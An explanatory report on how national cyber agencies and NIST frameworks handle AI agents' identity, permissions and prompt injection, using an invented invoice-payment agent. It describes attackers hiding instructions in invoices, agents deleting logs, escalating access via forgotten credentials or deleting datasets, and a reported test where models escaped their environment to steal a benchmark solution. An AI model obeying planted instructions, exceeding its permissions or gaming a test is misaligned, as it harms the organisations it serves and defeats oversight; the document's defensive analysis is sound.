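# Security controls for AI agents in national cyber guidance: identity, permissions and prompt injection

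## What is an AI agent, and why does it strain rules written for people and programs?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. While a chatbot only writes an answer, an agent can also send an email, change a database record or pay a bill. As companies and government departments connect agents to their mailboxes, files and financial systems, national cyber security agencies have started to advise them on how to identify an agent, what to let it do, and how to protect it from instructions that attackers plant in the material it reads.

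Most of that advice builds on access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what in a system. People designed access control decades ago with employees and ordinary programs in mind. An agent resembles both in some respects, so the rules partly fit it.

### What an agent is made of

In a 2026 public call for evidence, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, also lists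 outside data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an agent system.

An invented example illustrates the agent's parts here and the controls later. A company sets up an agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The agent reads supplier emails and invoices, looks up the matching contracts and prepares payments of up to $5,000. The accounts staff handle larger bills.

The model in this agent is an LLM that the company rents from an AI developer. The agent's instructions are a page or two of ordinary English from the company, including one to check each invoice against the contract. Its tools are small programs, one each for searching the mailbox, opening a contract and filling in a payment order. Its memory is a file of notes from earlier runs, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills in two parts. Its outside data are the emails, invoices and contracts, and people outside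 the company wrote much of this material.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), describes the cycle in which such parts work. The agent receives instructions, fetches more context based on them, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response.

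Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $3,200. The email triggers the scaffolding, which combines the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the email into one long text. From this text, the model generates a request, in a set format, to open the supplier's contract. The model cannot open anything itself, so the scaffolding carries out the request, using whatever access the company has given the agent, and adds the contract to the text. The model then generates another request from the longer text, perhaps for last month's invoice, to check whether the supplier has billed twice. After several such rounds, the model requests a payment order for $3,200, the scaffolding fills one in, and the agent sends the accounts staff a short report.

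A defender can place a check between the model's request and its execution, where it can block the request. But because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as a single long text, it may follow a sentence that an attacker has hidden in the invoice. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

Not every system that contains a language model counts as an agent. NIST asked only about systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the system, and left out chatbots and tools that only retrieve documents to answer questions. Booth and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. The invented agent falls within the scope of both documents because it has a payment tool, but it would not if it only summarised invoices.

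US federal pages now call AI agents "SI agents" because of an executive order of September 29, 2026. The order told executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Older documents keep their wording, according to the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, so one project can appear under both names. For example, the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* links to a concept paper with "AI Agent" in its title.

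### The vocabulary of access control

The basic terms are older than AI agents. The Federal CIO Council's *Federal Identity, Credential, and Access Management (FICAM) Roadmap and Implementation Guidance* (2009), an early attempt to give all US federal agencies one approach, explains several of them. A digital identity is a set of attributes that together single out one user within a system. A credential is what the user presents to prove that identity, such as a key, certificate, token or password. Credentials expire and need replacing, but the identity stays the same, just as a person does after renewing a passport.

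Authentication verifies a claimed identity, and authorization determines which actions the authenticated identity may take. When the example agent requests a file from the contract store, the store first checks the agent's certificate and then looks up whether this agent may read contracts. A request can pass the first check and fail the second, so a successful login is not enough to grant access.

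Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The invented agent should be able to read contracts but not edit them. Zero trust is a design that checks every request, even one from inside the network. Older designs trusted requests from office machines by default, so an intruder who reached one of those machines was trusted too.

A control is a defined safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check. For example, "The payment tool rejects any order above $5,000" is a control because an assessor can submit an order for $5,001 and check whether the tool rejects it. "Take care with payments" is not a control because it doesn't define anything an assessor could test.

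### An employee, a program and an agent

An employee who handles the invoice job is slow but accountable for the result. A conventional program is fast and follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. It reads the invoice number, finds the matching contract, compares the amounts, and either prepares the payment or stops with an error. Access control works well enough for both, for different reasons.

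Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program. An administrator can list the files and services the code uses, grant access to only those, and expect the list to hold until somebody changes the code. No such list exists for an agent. If an invoice arrives without a contract number, a program stops, but an agent may search the mailbox, open last year's contract or write to the supplier, and any of these could be sensible. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what actions it will need to take. Testing also helps less than it does with ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context varies.

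An administrator who cannot list the access an agent needs will be tempted to grant broad access. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who also worked on the concept paper, warn that agents try many paths to a goal and, with broad access, may use data or tools in ways nobody expected, and may even delete whole datasets. Fisher and Galluzzo add that even tight permissions may not be enough, since an agent can find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Their post is a warning from experienced practitioners and does not measure how often this happens.

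An agent's speed causes a different problem. A program is also fast, but it repeats the same few actions, so an organisation can approve them once. Employees vary their actions, but slowly enough for a colleague or a bank to notice something odd. An agent varies its actions at a program's pace, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that this can outrun human monitoring. The $5,000 limit in the invented example depends on an unstated assumption that payments are made slowly. An employee who set out to cheat might push through a few payments before somebody asked questions. An agent under an attacker's influence could quickly prepare 200 payments of $4,900, a total of $980,000, without breaking the limit. The company would also need a cap on the daily total.

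Periodic permission reviews are also designed for people, whose access needs usually change when they start a new job or project. An agent's needs can change from one invoice to the next. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, similar to the invented company's, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies recommend applying zero trust to agents by checking identity and authorization at each request.

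Agents also make it harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake. An employee who prepares a false payment can be fired or taken to court, and that prospect can deter some misuse that permissions cannot prevent. A program has nothing to lose, but somebody wrote each of its steps, so an investigator can find the faulty line and the person responsible for it. With the invented agent, the staff who wrote the instructions never chose the payment in question, and the AI developer has never heard of the supplier. Responsibility is even harder to trace when an employee gives an agent their password, which Fisher and Galluzzo say has quickly become a common way to give agents access, because the agent's actions are then logged under the employee's name. They want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them.

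Agents can also create sub-agents to do part of a task, sometimes out of the operator's sight. The joint guidance calls this "spawning". The Federal CIO Council describes a routine for issuing credentials that is reasonable for a new member of staff: an authorised individual sponsors the applicant, the applicant enrols, the issuer produces and delivers the credential, and somebody maintains it until it expires. A sub-agent that exists for forty seconds to read one contract has no obvious sponsor and may be gone before anyone could enrol it. If it uses its parent's credential instead, the contract store cannot distinguish between them.

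The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong within existing security frameworks, but that governance designed for humans does not always carry over to agents. Fisher and Galluzzo think many of the problems are the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. A reader commenting on their post objects that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

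The objection is correct, but it also applies to people. An accounts clerk's permissions don't stop the clerk from paying the wrong supplier. Companies accept that risk because training, supervision and the law cover what permissions can't. For programs, they rely on reading and testing the code. So the existing identifiers, keys and checks probably do carry over to agents, as Fisher and Galluzzo argue, but there is no settled replacement yet for the assurance that training, supervision, the law and code testing provide for people and programs.

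### Where "non-person entity" comes from

US policy already had a term for users that are not people. The Federal CIO Council's 2009 roadmap refers to verifying "an individual or non-person entity (NPE)", though nearly all of it is about individuals. It notes that many processes for managing a person's identity "may also be applied to NPEs", but that identity proofing typically does not apply because it relies on biographic and biometric data, which a device such as a router lacks.

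Officials almost certainly coined the term "non-person entity" for devices and services. Around 2010 the trade publication SecureIDNews, in *Common Access Card continues to pave the way*, reported a Defense Department (DoD) plan to extend certificates to non-person entities "such as routers, switches, hubs and even PDAs and laptops". DoD's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) and Public Key (PK) Enabling* (2011), its instruction on issuing and using certificates, lists only people as eligible users, from uniformed personnel to volunteers and foreign contractors, and provides separately for certificates for information systems, devices and code signing. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, gave servers and workstations as examples of non-person entities in a report for fiscal 2012, and a DoD page on certificates names web servers, network devices, routers and applications.

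The formal definition is wider. NIST's *non-person entity (NPE)*, a glossary entry that draws on a 2022 glossary for national security systems, covers anything non-human that has a digital identity and acts on computer networks, including organisations, hardware, software and information artifacts. The 2015 wording, reproduced in the Estonian glossary AKIT under *non-person entity*, used "hardware devices" and "software applications" where the later one has "objects". An AI agent fits both versions. Extending the word "identity" to NPEs took more effort. One definition in NIST's *identity* entry is the set of physical and behavioural characteristics by which an individual is uniquely recognisable, and the 2015 version of it adds a note that this also covers NPEs.

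By then, non-person entities were an established category in federal policy. After the White House budget office issued a new federal identity policy in May 2019, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, put cloud services for non-person entities on its roadmap. The Defense Department's identity strategy includes credentials for DoD "person/non-person entities" in its definition of the field.

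An agent therefore has a place in the existing scheme, and an organisation can issue it a certificate today as a non-person entity, a category familiar to everyone in the field. But the category groups entities only because they aren't people, which puts the hypothetical payments agent in the same class as a router, whose owner can read its configuration to see what it will do with the next packet. The DoD reference design for identity leaves access decisions to local administrators who understand the context and mission relevance of each person or non-person entity that needs access. That is reasonable to ask of an administrator for a router, but for an agent it means judging the relevance of requests that nobody could have listed on the day it went live.

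## Which governments have issued guidance on AI agents, and what force does it have?

Cyber agencies in at least nine countries have published advice that applies to AI agents. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued theirs jointly in May 2026. Singapore has published two texts, France and Germany wrote one together, and Finland has a guide. A European standard, developed from a British code of practice, also covers AI systems in general. None of the main texts creates a legal duty by itself, but a contract, a regulator's rule or a general security law may require an organisation to follow parts of them.

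### The joint guidance of May 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries also share intelligence in a partnership usually called Five Eyes.

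The six agencies wrote their guidance for government, critical infrastructure (services such as power and water) and industry. They sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.

Privilege risks come from what an agent has access to. The main example is a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also give smaller examples, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's. The category also covers attackers who steal an agent's keys and impersonate it.

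Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the scenario, a company builds an agent to sort customer support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its permissions. The system checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore use account functions that should require a new check each time, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

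Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with its legitimate access. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates, because updates cause restarts. In the agencies' main scenario, an insider asks a patching agent to install a security patch on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the IT group that is allowed to delete logs, but the agent does both tasks because its own permissions allow it.

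Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. One agent's false output can become the next agent's input, so a small error can spread. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

Accountability risks arise when it is hard to reconstruct events afterwards. If a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent together approve a wrong payment, an investigator may not be able to establish which part failed, because each agent did only a small part of the work and the logs are stored in different places.

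The risk categories overlap a good deal. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and a company's agent follows it and prepares a false payment. The agent's obedience is a behaviour risk, the access that made the payment possible is a privilege risk, and the difficulty of tracing the cause is an accountability risk. The categories work better as a checklist for designers than as a way to count incidents, and the agencies give no figures for how often these risks occur.

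The recommendations are grouped into four stages of a system's life. Those on design are mainly for developers, those on development are for developers and vendors, and those on deployment and operation are mainly for vendors and operators. A company that buys a finished agent would therefore start with the last two stages and use the first two to decide what to ask its supplier.

The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices across the four stages but do not rank them. Some are close to being controls. For example, an operator should deny access to any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry, and an assessor could test that with an unregistered key. Others, such as "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy", state a general aim without explaining how to achieve it. An appendix lists ordinary security measures that should be in place before any agent is deployed,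 including short-lived credentials and a tested incident response plan. That appendix is probably the best place for a small organisation to start.

### Low-risk tasks only?

The document's most restrictive advice is a single sentence in the introduction, which says that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The same introduction opens by saying that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Mission-critical tasks are hard to describe as low-risk. Either the agencies think that many existing deployments should stop, which they never state, or they mean the advice less strictly than it reads.

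Most of the document supports the looser reading. In the conclusion, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks come later. For high-stakes actions, they want several agents to agree and a human to approve. Some of this advice could serve as a safety net, since the agencies worry that an agent approved for low-risk work may drift into riskier work by itself. But they also recommend phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy", which makes little sense for an agent that must never go beyond low-risk work.

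Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, quoted the low-risk sentence near the top of its report. CISA left it out of the list of recommendations in its announcement and mentioned only that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, so readers of the two could easily come away with different impressions.

The guidance also does not define "low-risk". The agencies come closest when they recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the invented company's case, a payment of $3,200 is small, but a bank may not be able to recover it, and supplier contracts are often confidential. An accounts manager could call the agent's job routine while an auditor called it sensitive, and the guidance would not settle which of them was right.

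The agencies think methods for testing agents are so immature that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible". If that is right, an organisation can't know how safe its agent is, so it makes sense to limit the damage a failure could do. The agencies therefore ask organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until the methods improve. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be less risky than automating it.

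Governments have meanwhile made plans for agents that go well beyond low-risk work. The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on March 6, about eight weeks before the joint guidance. Two of the six agencies that signed the low-risk advice are part of the US government. The strategy mentions agentic AI twice, both times in a chapter on keeping the US lead in new technology. The administration promises to adopt and promote agentic AI quickly, as a secure way to expand "network defense and disruption", and to use diplomacy so that generative and agentic AI advance "innovation and global stability". The strategy does not cover how to identify an agent, limit its permissions or protect it from prompt injection.

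Australia's position has a similar tension. On July 24, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a test at OpenAI in which AI models had left their testing environment. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards for the test, a benchmark of the models' maximum hacking ability. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the benchmark's solution.

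The directorate assessed that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security. It advised them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". This advice follows the looser wording of the May conclusion and drops the introduction's stricter statement that agents belong only in low-risk work.

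The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, another co-author, is looking for partners to build a national system named Cyber Shield, which does not yet exist. According to SecurityWeek, teams of agents would find and automatically repair vulnerabilities, and detect and contain break-ins, across government and private networks.

A national agency with its own specialists can take risks that a small firm should avoid, so these positions don't flatly contradict each other. But the low-risk rule is hard to apply to cyber defence, because a defending agent needs wide access to be useful. The agent that deleted the firewall logs in the agencies' scenario was a security tool. The rule makes most sense as a starting position for organisations that are new to agents, and the American and British governments evidently don't intend to limit themselves to it.

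### The British code and the European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on January 31, 2025, before the joint guidance. In a public consultation beforehand, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan. The code covers all kinds of AI systems and has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to disposal. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations. The code is voluntary, so the requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow it.

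Several provisions fit agents fairly well, even though agents were not the main concern in early 2025. Under provision 2.6, developers and operators shall give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and shall assess the risk of those permissions. This is the principle of least privilege, and it would stop the invented company from letting its agent edit contracts. Operators shall also log system and user actions. Where human oversight is a risk control, developers or operators shall build technical measures to support it.

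The code has gaps where agents differ from other AI systems. It has no provision on an agent's identity, so nothing in it expressly prevents the company from letting the agent log in as an accounts clerk. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the system reads, among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 13 principles names it. The closest provisions are general ones on withstanding adversarial attacks and cleaning inputs. A company could follow both in good faith without testing how its agent handles a malicious invoice.

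The government always meant the code to become an international standard, and it has largely succeeded. It submitted the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as makers of European standards. ETSI first produced a technical specification and then, in December 2025, a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*.

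The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and five phases. When ETSI (2026) announced it in January, it listed nearly the same AI-specific risks as the British code's introduction, including indirect prompt injection. The standard covers systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI, that are meant for real use. This includes agents built on language models, though the standard is not specifically about them.

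ETSI has begun to present the standard as a basis for agents too. For its security conference in October 2026, ETSI (2026) scheduled a talk by Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible, titled "EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". "Baseline" is a fair description, since most measures that make AI systems in general safer also help with agents. The follow-up that ETSI announced in January, a technical report on generative AI, covers other matters, such as deepfakes, misinformation and copyright.

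British organisations can now choose between two closely related texts, the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) and the ETSI standard. On the code's landing page, officials promised to update the code and its implementation guide to mirror the standard. In January 2026 the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that it expected this to happen soon. In May 2026 the landing page still listed no change since the original publication.

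### Singapore's two texts

Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing guidance specifically about agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers governance in general, including who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) covers security.

Singapore's IMDA released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on May 20, 2026, and updated it again on June 5. IMDA revised the framework after comments from more than 60 companies and describes it as "a living document". It is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It has four parts: limiting risks at the outset, keeping humans accountable, technical controls, and responsible use by the people who work with the agent.

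IMDA covers the two subjects missing from the British code's principles, prompt injection and agent identity. It lists prompt injection among the risks that agents inherit from language models. It wants each agent to have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, but acknowledges that current identity systems handle agents that serve several users or create sub-agents poorly.

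IMDA treats risk as a matter of degree, while the joint guidance, read strictly, limits agents to low-risk tasks. In one IMDA case study, Dayos, a Singapore company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

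That is a workable answer to the question the six agencies left open, because Dayos had to decide in advance which tasks count as low-risk. It also shows that "low-risk" is a loose term. Dayos observes that a password reset is fully reversible, but an attacker who obtains one can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it.

A second case study would probably fail the joint guidance's test altogether. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read sensitive documents, including customers' tax submissions and property records, and draft a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. IMDA presents the system as an example of sound design because the agents perform narrow tasks, start only when a set workflow triggers them, and leave every decision to staff. The Five Eyes agencies would presumably approve of those limits, but the introduction to their guidance advises against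 using agents for sensitive tasks, however good the limits are.

The two cases show how an organisation can apply the framework, but not how well the result works, because neither company gives an error rate.

The other Singapore text is an addendum on agents to CSA's guidelines for securing AI systems. CSA consulted the public on a draft in 2025 and announced the final version on June 17, 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The addendum sets out practical measures for "system owners", the organisations responsible for an AI system, and is to be read with the main guidelines. The measures are voluntary. IMDA had already cited the draft in its own text, for the parts of an agent and for ways to analyse threats.

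### France, Germany and Finland

France's cyber agency, ANSSI, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, published a joint paper that applies the principle of zero trust to systems built on language models, a wider group than agents. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the paper on a page dated May 12, 2026, but Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) had already reported its publication in August 2025. The Privacy Daily article mistakenly named France's data protection authority as the co-author.

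ANSSI and the BSI recommend limiting a system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. Their stated aim is to raise awareness among IT professionals. The Five Eyes guidance makes the same three recommendations nine months later, which is expected because both groups started from the same zero trust principles. The practical difference is that ANSSI and the BSI allow critical decisions if a human supervises them.

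The BSI has separate guidance on attacks that manipulate a language model through its input. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the guidance is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a ready-made model. It explicitly covers prompt injection and recommends measures including filtering and monitoring, which make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection.

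Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, has a guide specifically about agents, *Cybersecurity of AI Agents*. It distinguishes simple agents, learning agents and multi-agent systems, and places prompt injection first among the threats to AI systems.

Data protection authorities have also commented on AI agents. The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes a note on agents by the French authority, the CNIL, as the latest in a quickly growing body of commentary from regulators, including those of the UK and Spain. These authorities focus on protecting personal data, which overlaps with security when an agent can read a mailbox or a customer file. Unlike most cyber agencies, they also enforce a law.

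The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Date | Status | Who it addresses | Binding by itself? | Names agent identity? | Names prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 1, 2026 | Final | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | No | Yes | Yes |
| US cyber strategy, White House | March 6, 2026 | Final | Mainly the federal government | No new duties for others | No | No |
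| AI security code, UK government | January 31, 2025 | Final, update promised | Developers, operators, holders of data | No | No | Only in the introduction |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | December 2025 | Final | Vendors, integrators, operators | No | Not in the UK code behind it | Yes, in ETSI's announcement |
| Agent governance framework, IMDA | May 20, 2026, updated June 5 | Final, under regular revision | Organisations deploying agents | No | Yes | Yes |
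| Addendum on agents, CSA Singapore | June 17, 2026 | Final | Owners of AI systems | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Zero trust principles, ANSSI and BSI | August 2025 | Final | IT professionals | No | Not in ANSSI's summary | Not in ANSSI's summary |

All of these texts are final, unlike NIST's control overlays for AI, which are still in preparation. But most of them are too vague for an organisation to build a system from without further specifications.

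### How voluntary advice becomes binding

The joint guidance is written to have no legal effect. Its disclaimer describes the material as general, states that it should not be treated as legal advice, and excludes liability for losses from relying on it. If the invented company follows every recommendation and still loses $980,000 to a manipulated agent, it has no claim against the six agencies.

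The simplest way to make such a text binding is through a contract. A customer, often a government department, can require its suppliers to follow a named code or standard. A supplier that signs and then ignores the text breaks the contract, though the text remains voluntary for everyone else. An organisation that follows the British code shall examine any outside provider it works with, and should make sure that the provider follows the code too. It should also check that its contracts with cloud companies support compliance. If the invented company adopted the code, it would have to examine the AI developer that rents it the model, and the developer might face similar questions from hundreds of other customers.

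IMDA likewise advises organisations to settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with suppliers of agents. A ministry or a large bank can insist on its own terms, but a firm with ten employees normally accepts the supplier's. If a small firm can't get the terms it needs, IMDA advises it to reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Industry regulators, such as those for banking or energy, can also give a standard force by referring to it in their rules or asking about it during inspections. The companies they supervise then have little choice but to follow it. A regulator could adopt the recommendation on unregistered keys almost as it stands, since an inspector can test it. But it would have to define "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" before adopting that wording, because the six agencies did not.

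In the United States, federal policy currently leans against new rules. In its cyber strategy, the White House argues that cyber defence should not become "a costly checklist" and promises to streamline regulation and reduce the burden of compliance. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, an analysis by an association for technology in higher education, found no new regulatory obligations in the strategy or the accompanying executive order on cybercrime. The strategy also commits the government to zero trust on federal networks and to changes in procurement. These commitments could affect companies that sell agents to the government, but the procurement changes are meant to remove barriers for sellers, so stricter security terms are far from certain.

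General security laws can apply to AI agents without any new rules. Many laws require "appropriate" or "reasonable" security and leave regulators and courts to decide what that means. Data protection law is one example, and the UK government reminds readers of the code that this law may apply to them whenever an AI system uses personal data. After a breach, an investigator would ask what a careful organisation would have done, and published advice from the national cyber agency is natural evidence of that. Since May 2026, it has been much harder for a company that gave its agent access to every mailbox to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, because six agencies have used almost exactly this case as an example of excessive permissions. The disclaimer does not help the company, because it limits only the agencies' liability.

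This route is slow and unpredictable, however. It usually applies after the damage has been done, and two courts may disagree about what was reasonable. Better-known texts also carry more weight, which gives the joint guidance an advantage over a more precise document that few people have read.

EU laws often set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard for a particular law, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of that law. Following it remains optional, but showing compliance any other way is more work. EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body EVS lists the standard as valid from December 31, 2025, and enters "None" under directives or regulations.

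The clearest change so far has been from advice to formal standard, which took about two years. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The British code built on those guidelines, and ETSI turned the code into a specification and then a European standard. Each step made it easier for a customer or regulator to cite the text. The British code may next be updated, and the standard may be recognised under an EU law, though no date has been announced for that recognition. The joint guidance on agents is still at the advice stage. If it follows at a similar pace, a formal standard based on it would arrive around 2028.

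## How far do existing control frameworks cover AI agents?

The main US security frameworks cover an agent's accounts, connections and tools fairly well, because those are ordinary computer systems. They do much less about the model's choice of what to do next. NIST began work on additions for AI in August 2025, but by early December 2026 it had not published a set of controls for agents.

### The control catalogue and its companions

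SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It contains about a thousand controls and control enhancements (optional additions that strengthen a control) in 20 families, including Access Control (AC), Identification and Authentication (IA), Audit and Accountability (AU), and System and Information Integrity (SI).

Each control has a requirement and a discussion, which explains the requirement but adds no duties. Many requirements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review user accounts. Organisations use only part of the catalogue. A federal agency first rates the harm a system's failure could cause as low, moderate or high. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives a starting set of controls, called a baseline, for each rating. The agency then adds, drops or adjusts controls to fit the system.

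Another companion, SP 800-53A, is for assessors. For each control, it lists statements to confirm and up to three ways to confirm them: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the safeguard. To check the invented company's $5,000 limit on its agent's payments, an assessor could look up the setting in the payment tool, ask staff which people can change it, and submit an order for $5,001.

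NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), from February 2024, works at a higher level. It lists 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. One of them, PR.AA-01, is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. The organisation decides how to do that, but NIST points to controls that can help. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, matches this outcome with 14 controls from SP 800-53.

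Federal agencies must use SP 800-53 under the federal information security law, FISMA, and a binding standard, FIPS 200. Contractors that run systems for an agency must use it too, and cloud companies that sell to agencies generally have to meet baselines drawn from it. A 2017 executive order also required agencies to use the CSF. For other organisations, including the invented company, both frameworks are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them.

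### Five controls applied to the payment agent

Service identification and authentication (IA-09) requires an organisation to identify and authenticate the services and applications it has chosen before they communicate with others. In the invented company, the contract store would accept requests only from programs with a valid certificate. It would reject a criminal's program and could tell the payment agent from one that books travel. But the certificate shows only which program sent the request, so if an attacker's invoice had misled the model, the agent would still present a valid certificate. The control also doesn't specify whether each sub-agent needs its own certificate. IA-09 isn't in any of the three baselines, so an organisation could meet its baseline without applying it.

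Least privilege (AC-06) gives the company good reason to block the agent from editing contracts or opening payroll files, but it does not define how large a task is. The company could define the task as paying all suppliers, which requires access to every supplier's contract, or as checking one invoice, which requires access to a single contract. Both definitions satisfy the control, but a malicious invoice could expose every contract under the first and only one under the second. The control also does not limit how much the agent can pay, so it would not prevent 200 payments of $4,900.

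Input validation (SI-10) works well on the structured parts of an invoice. The company can check that the invoice number has the right format, that the amount is positive, and that the bank account matches the one on file for that supplier. The bank account check alone would stop a common kind of fraud, in which a criminal sends a realistic invoice with a new account number. Free text is harder to validate, because a sentence such as "our new account has already been verified" contains only valid characters and is normal English. An enhancement, SI-10(05), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company could apply it by accepting invoices only through a web form for known suppliers, but it would then have much less need for an agent that can read emails.

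Impact analysis (CM-04) requires an organisation to examine a planned change for security effects before making it. In an outline of controls for predictive AI, which forecasts things such as machine failures, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The same is true of agents. Suppose an employee wants to change an agent's instructions from "check each invoice against the contract" to "check invoices against the contract where possible". If the company treats the instructions as part of the system's configuration, CM-04 requires someone to assess the edit first. But no one can tell from the new wording alone how often the agent would skip the check. The AI developer may also update the rented model, and the company can analyse that change only if it knows about it.

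Finally, the control on the content of audit records (AU-03) requires a log to show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended and who or what was involved. The company would have a record that its agent prepared an order for $3,200 at 10:42 and that the payment tool accepted it. An investigator would also want to know which text led the model to make the request. An organisation can read the control as requiring a copy of that text, but a conventional log without it can also meet the control.

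Assessors face a similar problem. They can test the $5,000 limit with one order, because the payment tool applies the same rule each time, but the model's output varies. Suppose the agent obeys a particular malicious invoice once in 200 attempts. An assessor who submits it once has a 99.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who submits it 100 times still has a 61% chance. An assessor would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, and those attempts would cover only one wording of one invoice. SP 800-53A lets assessors vary how thoroughly they test, but it has no procedure for choosing the number of attempts.

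### How NIST builds an overlay

An overlay adapts the general catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from its project on overlays for AI, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance, and fill in the blanks in the requirements. NIST is reusing the catalogue because many organisations already apply its controls and have procedures for checking them. NIST also says in the meeting slides that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any other software.

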